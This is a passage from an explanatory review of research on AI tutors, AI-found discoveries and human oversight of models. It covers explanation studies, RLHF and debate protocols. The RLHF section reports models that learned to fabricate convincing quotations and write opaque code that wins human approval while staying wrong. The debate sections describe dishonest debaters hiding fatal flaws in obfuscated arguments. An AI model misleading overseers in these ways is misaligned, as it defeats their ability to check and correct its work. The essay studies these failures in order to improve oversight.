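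| Model | Problems solved | Replies preferred to the teacher's | Same, in longer conversations | Pupil's first mistake located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 94% | 64% | 66% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 6% | 5% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 45% | 41% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, solved 88% of the problems, but the judge almost never preferred its replies. The small Llama model solved far fewer and matched LearnLM on short conversations.

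Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between solving ability and teaching ability, but their figures better support the weaker claim that solving ability barely predicts teaching ability. Across all eight models they tested, the correlation between the first two columns is about −0.06, and LearnLM ranked first or tied for first in both.

GPT-4o's score also depended heavily on its instructions. With a prompt that listed good teaching habits, such as asking guiding questions and not overwhelming the student, the judge preferred its replies 82% of the time instead of 50%. GPT-4o could do more when asked, like the surgeons who recalled more steps when an interviewer prompted them. Most of the other models gained little or got worse with the longer prompt.

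These models are now old, and the scores measure whether a reply resembles good teaching. As in Cho and colleagues' experiment with novice tutors, no pupil had to learn anything from the replies. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark, KMP-Bench, which judges replies against six teaching principles and tests individual tutoring skills separately. It assesses a tutor's replies in more detail, but measuring what pupils learn from them requires testing the pupils without the tutor.

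### Knowing what a learner will find hard

To choose what to explain, a tutor also has to predict where a learner will get stuck. Research on the expert blind spot found that human experts are often bad at this. A model that can do a step easily might misjudge its difficulty in the same way, or it might do better because its training data includes many questions from confused beginners.

The last column of the MathTutorBench table shows how often each model found the first wrong step in a pupil's written solution. GPT-4o found it only 37% of the time, despite solving 90% of such problems itself. This is relevant because a tutor that can't find a mistake on the page will struggle to explain it. But finding a mistake after a pupil has made it doesn't require knowing that pupils tend to make it, so the column doesn't measure that knowledge.

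A direct test would be to give a model a set of problems, ask it what share of twelve-year-olds would get each one wrong, and compare its estimates with real exam results. Repeating the test with stronger and weaker models would show whether greater ability makes the estimates less accurate. Asking the model why pupils go wrong would also help, because a model could learn that fractions are hard without knowing which misunderstanding to correct.

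### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

In all these trials, human teachers already knew the material. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, makes a harder test possible. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that people didn't have and teach them to some of the world's best players.

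AlphaZero has a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure, which looks ahead. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights on the units inside the network. They looked for concepts as follows:

1. They picked positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. An idea that matters in such positions is probably one that the program learned late.
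2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and some weaker lines that its search had considered.
3. They looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher total than the weaker ones at every move, while keeping the weights as few and small as possible.

If $z_t^{+}$ is the activity of the units at move $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activity at the same point in a weaker line, the task is to find non-zero weights $v$ that

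$$\text{minimise } \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every } t$$

In a hypothetical network with only three units, the activity might be 2, 5 and 1 in the line AlphaZero chose and 2, 3 and 4 in a weaker line. Putting all the weight on the middle unit gives the chosen line a total of 5 and the weaker line a total of 3, so that unit may represent a goal of AlphaZero's play. Some plans work by preventing something, and for those the researchers reversed the inequality, so that the chosen line had to have the lower total.

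This produces many candidates, including ideas people already know and patterns that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove both kinds.

To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers collected other positions that fitted the same weights. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it to imitate the finished program on some of them, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy trained on the concept's positions improved much faster. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

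The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. A concept that passes is unusual in the sample of human games, though some player may still know it.

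### What four grandmasters learned

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would play, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

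| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens the defence of Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade and one that would lose here without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the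 lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and with four people it can't be much more. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the ordinary standard error can't be much below 0.3. If it is close to 0.3, the average gain is still more than two standard errors above zero.

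The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The researchers divided the puzzles between the phases at random, but there were so few that the later ones may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned a general lesson, such as to look for a quiet, strange-looking move, which would help with any AlphaZero puzzle. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think such experienced players are less prone to it. The experiment with earlier versions of AlphaZero had a suitable control, because one copy trained on random positions. Showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have provided an equivalent control.

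If the improvement was real, examples can teach without stated reasons. AlphaZero's moves, like MYCIN's rules, came without reasons, but the grandmasters could work out many of the reasons themselves. A beginner who saw the queen move in another puzzle would probably remember only where the queen went, but one grandmaster explained that the move stopped a knight from reaching a good square, protected a pawn and prepared an advance on the other side of the board.

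The grandmasters may not have been able to state the whole idea either. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. So the grandmasters might have gained performance knowledge they couldn't fully justify, like some of MYCIN's physicians.

The study also counted a solution as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, where the program's results are good evidence that its moves are sound. But the same lessons would have taught one of AlphaZero's mistakes just as effectively, because someone can learn to predict a model's answers without necessarily learning to judge them.

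### A counterexample that came before its explanation

In mathematics, people can sometimes judge an answer without any of this learning. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, published a computer-checked verification dated the same day.

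The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Suppose that such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that it then never sends *any* two points to the same place, however far apart they are. With one variable this is true, because the only such maps are straight lines like $2x + 3$. The counterexample has three variables:

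$$\begin{aligned} F(x,y,z) = \big(&(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ &y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ &2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big) \end{aligned}$$

It sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone who knows school algebra can check this. For the second point, $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, and the first line of the formula gives

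$$-\tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94 \cdot \tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$$

The rest of the check is to calculate the map's Jacobian determinant. It must never be zero if neighbouring points are to stay apart, and it is −2 everywhere.

None of this explains why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have contained more than a thousand terms that vary with $x$, $y$ and $z$, and they all cancel. Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, and Tao wrote the post to work through it for himself.

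Tao's account starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$ can come from three such pairs, because any of its three factors could be the linear one. So three different inputs give the same output, as the counterexample requires. But neighbouring inputs never give the same output. If the linear factor is $t-1$ and the cubic changes very slightly, the factor's root stays near 1, so we can still identify the factor. This works as long as the linear and quadratic polynomials don't share a root, and he imposes an equation to ensure they don't. The equation also rules out trivial changes, such as doubling one polynomial and halving the other.

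At this stage the inputs have four dimensions and don't form an ordinary space with freely chosen coordinates, so Tao restricts the cubics to a three-dimensional slice. For a suitable slice, three free coordinates completely describe the matching pairs, and writing the multiplication in those coordinates gives the formula above, apart from trivial changes. The three points that the formula sends to the same output correspond to the three ways to split one cubic.

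The arithmetic is enough to show whether the conjecture is false, but the factorisation is much more useful to someone looking for another counterexample, because it shows which parts of the construction make the counterexample work and suggests what to vary. The factorisation is a reconstructed explanation and may not resemble how Fable reached the map.

It is also incomplete. The construction works only for one type of slice, and Tao writes that he can confirm this by calculation but has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach and explained which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

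## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

Many answers are harder to check than the Jacobian counterexample, and the overseer has to decide from the model's explanation whether to accept them. An explanation can improve that decision in one way and worsen it in another, and a single accuracy score combines both effects.

### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. An overseer who sees only the answers accepts 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations added, the same overseer accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

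| | Answers only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Total mistakes | 32 | 20 |

Total mistakes fall by more than a third, so the explanations would look successful in an experiment that reported only accuracy. But the overseer now accepts 12 wrong answers instead of 8. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is 30 points in both columns. By that measure, the overseer has become more willing to accept answers in general and no better at telling which are right. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also make 20 mistakes.

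Whether the explanations are worth having depends on what each mistake costs. If rejecting a right answer costs 1 and accepting a wrong one costs $k$, the totals are equal when

$$24 + 8k = 8 + 12k, \quad \text{so } k = 4$$

If accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it could easily be for drug doses, this overseer would do better without the explanations.

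Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept, which here rises from 40% to 60%. Some researchers instead report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. This second measure also depends on the model's accuracy. If only 50 of the 100 answers had been right, it would have been 36% instead of 12.5% for the overseer without explanations, even with the same behavior.

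Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by whether each answer turns out to be correct. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, following the system is sensible even when it errs. That seems right for one decision, but an overseer whose job is to catch rare errors still needs to know how many they would miss. Fok and Weld also give an example in which catching errors isn't enough to ensure a correct final answer. A system is right 10% of the time, and two people can tell perfectly when it is right and solve the problem themselves when it isn't. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so their final accuracy is 82% and 55%.

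### Explanations in earlier decision aids

Before language models were widely used, researchers tested explanations on people using systems that classified reviews or predicted loan defaults. People often made better decisions with the explanations. But in the experiments reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the system was usually much better than the people. In one experiment, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the system alone managed 87.0%. When the system is that much better, trusting it blindly also raises people's scores.

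Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from law school admission tests. Everyone who got help saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was highlighted text, and for the law school questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

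On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the system 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the system's confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, it raised accuracy by 5% even when the answer was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes without help.

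A recent meta-analysis of 33 studies, Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found a similar result. Advice with an explanation improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without an explanation. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the explanation would add less than one point. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, which could be chance. Haag measured total accuracy, so people may have accepted more of the model's errors even where their overall performance improved. The explanations were also of older kinds, such as highlighted features and similar past cases, and people may react differently to several paragraphs of fluent reasoning.

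### Traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested such reasoning on people who would struggle to check it. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

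The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments after the first model had answered.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
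| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments but not for traces. People accepted wrong answers about as often with a trace as with no explanation, and they accepted many more right ones. With summaries, they accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than with no explanation. People did accept wrong answers least often with two-sided explanations, which would matter most to an overseer for whom those errors are especially harmful.

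All of these differences could be due to chance. Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point advantage of two-sided explanations over no explanation is about one standard error. The trace's 15-point advantage in the last column is about one and a half. The results show more clearly that people did badly in every condition. They accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, and even the best groups judged only 60.4% of answers correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

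People were poor judges of what helped them. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though the argument came from a different model that had no part in producing the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers with traces people found unhelpful were wrong, so a trace that makes no sense to the reader may be a useful warning, and replacing it with a tidy summary could remove that warning.

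*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions that involved evaluating trust, and a language model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. These figures combine cases where the model's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether the volunteers also accepted more of its errors.

### Finding the faulty step

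An overseer may also want to know where an argument goes wrong. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong had GPT-5 write solutions in six formats to school arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that combine facts from several passages. They planted a single error in some of the solutions and had 50 people, recruited through class announcements, pick out the faulty step or decide there was none.

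| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
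| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Most common answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |

Preference, trust and error detection differed most clearly for the plan. It was readers' favourite format and came second for their willingness to rely on it, but they located little more than half of its planted errors, compared with nearly all of those in plain step-by-step reasoning.

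The false-alarm rates are weaker evidence because they come from few judgements. Each format received about 50, split between correct and faulty solutions, and rates of 7.7% and 20.8% match two false alarms in 26 judgements and five in 24. Lim and colleagues nonetheless emphasise that the format participants most often named as best for locating errors, the series of smaller questions, had the highest false-alarm rate of the six. But participants also located 90.5% of the planted errors in that format, so their opinion of it was roughly right.

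Each person saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. Anyone who noticed that two versions disagreed had a strong clue that one was wrong. An overseer who sees only one solution would probably find fewer errors.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people noticed fewer flaws in a model's reasoning when they agreed with its verdict. Agreement was also the strongest influence on how much they trusted the model, even when its reasoning was flawed. Missed flaws can do harm even when the verdict is right. In an experiment with 160 people, *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found that wrong explanations attached to correct advice led people to infer bad strategies, and the effects persisted after the collaboration ended.

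### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld explain these mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, if a system says only that a maze has a way out, the person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system also draws a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

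Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments and looked for cases in which a person and a system together did better than either alone. This happened in all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the system's answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the person and system together also did better than either alone when the person saw just the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could see the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification.

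A better test deliberately varies how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) did this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a system that was right 80% of the time. The system explained its answer by highlighting a path, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

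On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, seeing the path did not change how often people followed wrong suggestions. On 50 by 50 mazes, which take much longer to solve, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the path. The researchers had also expected an effect on 25 by 25 mazes but did not find one. In the later studies, people relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted line rather than written directions like "left, up, right". They also relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more for a right answer.

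Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance of an error that would waste 50 minutes. Checking is then worth up to 10 minutes. An explanation that cuts the time needed from 30 minutes to 5 should lead the reader to check. But if the explanation is so fluent that the reader now puts the chance of an error at 1 in 20, checking is worth only 2.5 minutes, and the reader will skip it even though it has become much easier.

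The account explains the older results well. Fok and Weld describe a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting the praise shows why a system classified the review as positive, but the reader still has to read the rest to check whether the system was right. Highlighting "Ulm" in a trusted biography, however, is enough to check an answer about where Einstein was born. MYCIN's printed rules resemble the highlighted praise because they showed what led to the advice but did not help a physician check it.

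The account fits the 2026 studies less neatly. Plain steps are easy to check one at a time, as the account would predict, but so are a plan's steps, and readers found far fewer errors in those. Lim and colleagues did not vary the effort of checking separately from the format, so their results can't properly test the account. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't verify the answers. On this account, every explanation should have been nearly useless to them. The gap between right and wrong answers was larger with all four kinds of explanation than with none, though that could be due to chance.

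The two-sided explanations may have worked partly by showing people what to check. In one published example, the model had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer was that it would be wrong if a certain part of the calculation came to −1 instead of 1. Someone who can do that part has a short, specific check, but someone who can't has only a reason for doubt, which lowers acceptance of right answers as well as wrong ones.

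Easy verification also has limits. A path that crosses a wall fails, but there may be another way out, so a person who rejects the answer still has to solve the maze. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it more important for an explanation to be verifiable than faithful. Every wrong answer in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes came with a visible fault, but a language model's wrong answers may not, especially if its training has rewarded it for hiding faults from readers.

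### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters miss certain mistakes, answers containing those mistakes still score highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of RLHF with two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they could run the programs on their own tests.

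| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human ratings of arguments for an answer | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but the share of their answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. A developer who relied on those approvals would have thought the models were steadily improving.

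In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. Asked about open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of economic figures, and one evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. Training also made the model's programs harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators had to depend on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet its clearer layout made the fault easy to find. In Fok and Weld's terms, training had made the model's work harder to verify. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they were not being lazy.

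Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train their programming models on, so they used the two simplest tests as a stand-in, because their evaluators tended to write only a couple of simple tests for each program. The programming result is therefore not strictly about human approval, and only ten students judged the programs. For comparison, the researchers also rewarded models for being correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to be a reward that a model can earn by looking right. Kirchner and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded a prover only for convincing a verifier and its accuracy collapsed.

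Training on automatically checked answers, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, avoids this reward. But a program can't check most advice, summaries or explanations this way, so developers still need to measure what people think of them. Palod and colleagues suspect that training on approval made their one-sided arguments so persuasive. They cite a 2025 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, in which training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided arguments than in any other condition, but all of those arguments came from a single model, which wasn't compared with a version trained differently.

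## Whether debate gives a judge what one explanation leaves out

A model that earns approval for its explanations gains nothing by mentioning the best evidence against its answer. In consultancy, where one model argues for one answer, the judge (a person or a weaker model) has to find that evidence. The judge can often ask questions, but has to know what to ask. In debate, a second model argues the opposite case and succeeds only if the judge agrees with it, so it has an incentive to look for what the first model left out.

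The wrong solution to the paint problem, from OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment, shows how this could work. One debater argues that the flatmates owe $100 each because 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon takes 3.25 gallons, so they have to buy four. The opponent can accept the floor area, the price and the need to buy whole gallons, and dispute only the division by pointing out that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, which is enough. The first debater must then deny that 3 × 400 is 1,200 or give up the answer, and the judge can settle the dispute by doing that multiplication.

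An opponent can also bring up facts that the explanation never mentioned. In the meningitis case, a judge would find no faulty step in the explanation about steroids, even though it left out the patient's week of headache. An opponent arguing for tuberculosis would start with the headache. The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested also gave people arguments against an answer, but one model wrote both sides, and neither side replied to the other.

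### How a short debate can test a long argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training models through a zero-sum debate game. Two models, Alice and Bob, answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides who won. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six.

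1. Alice has to divide her count between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
2. Bob disputes the upper half, which has only two. Alice claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob disputes 13 to 16. Alice claims one prime in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16.
4. Bob disputes the last pair. Alice has to name a number and chooses 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5.

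Each round halves the range, so exposing a false count of the primes up to a million would take about 20 rounds. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether one number is prime. This is enough to reject Alice's answer, but it doesn't teach the judge how to count primes.

The full reason for an answer is a tree containing every point, every reply and every reply to a reply. A debate follows one path through it. If Bob is good enough to steer towards any false branch, Alice's survival on one path is evidence for the whole tree. Irving and colleagues express this with a formula. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict on a question $q$. With one explainer, and then with a debate, the answer is yes if

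$$\exists x\; H(q,x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

The formula on the left requires only some explanation $x$ that the judge accepts, while the one on the right requires an opening statement $x_0$ that Alice can defend whatever Bob replies. If the judge can do only fairly quick calculations, the left formula covers NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. The right formula covers PSPACE, which is probably much larger than NP and includes perfect play in many board games.

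The judge may not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof in which both debaters agree that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. If one debater then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who knows none of these terms can see that the denial is wrong. They expected this example to make readers uneasy, and said that only experiments could show whether people judge such steps reliably.

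Arguments that combine many weak signs are harder to debate. MYCIN often reached a diagnosis by adding up evidence, so showing that one sign is weak would not refute it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, so making debaters commit to an answer helps.

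### Flaws hidden among many steps

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half contained the false count. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people about physics problems in which the honest debater often did not know which part of the argument was wrong. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument.

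Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses a very large number. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some value $X$ and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but they saw nothing in the physics arguments that would alert a judge in the same way.

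Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and nobody knows which. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 95% chance of missing the error. A sound argument of the same length would also pass. The honest debater can say only that there is probably an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about the sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument whose every step a layperson can check. An expert may trust a concept because of long experience, without having derived it from anything simpler. To persuade a layperson, even an honest expert may have to give a reconstructed explanation that differs from their own reasoning, and their intuition may not help much in finding mistakes in it. Some of MYCIN's physicians similarly followed rules successfully without being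 able to justify them. An opponent in a debate can demand the missing reason from such an expert, but the expert may not have one.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty in computational terms. A model's own calculation can be short while the version a person could judge is too long to write out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win. But as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting why every part of the code works.

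### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice chooses one of them and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They break that claim down in the same way and continue until a person can judge the claim that remains.

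Alice's winnings depend on how large Bob's error is, and she loses if she picks the wrong direction. Until the last round, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's earlier probability with the one his newer probabilities imply. In the last round, it uses the person's verdict.

Suppose Alice offers ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one is false and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains little by hiding the flaw, and Bob doesn't have to find it.

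Bob could also cast doubt on a true argument this way, so an honest Alice needs two further conditions to be sure of winning. One is that she can correctly answer every smaller claim that her argument uses. The other is that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

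$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where a lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives a $\rho$ of 4. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, a single wrong step in a random place gives each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, yet it overturns the conclusion. This argument has a $\rho$ of 1,000. The payoff that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice shrinks quickly as $\rho$ grows, so the protocol suits a review of many studies much better than a long proof.

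If either condition fails, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but the protocol may also reject true ones. This failure is fairly safe, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs the answer. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The theorem's limit on his computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims at each stage. With ten claims, this factor is more than a billion. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors later found and corrected by changing the definition of stability.

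### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The first experiments with natural language were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not help people who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either.

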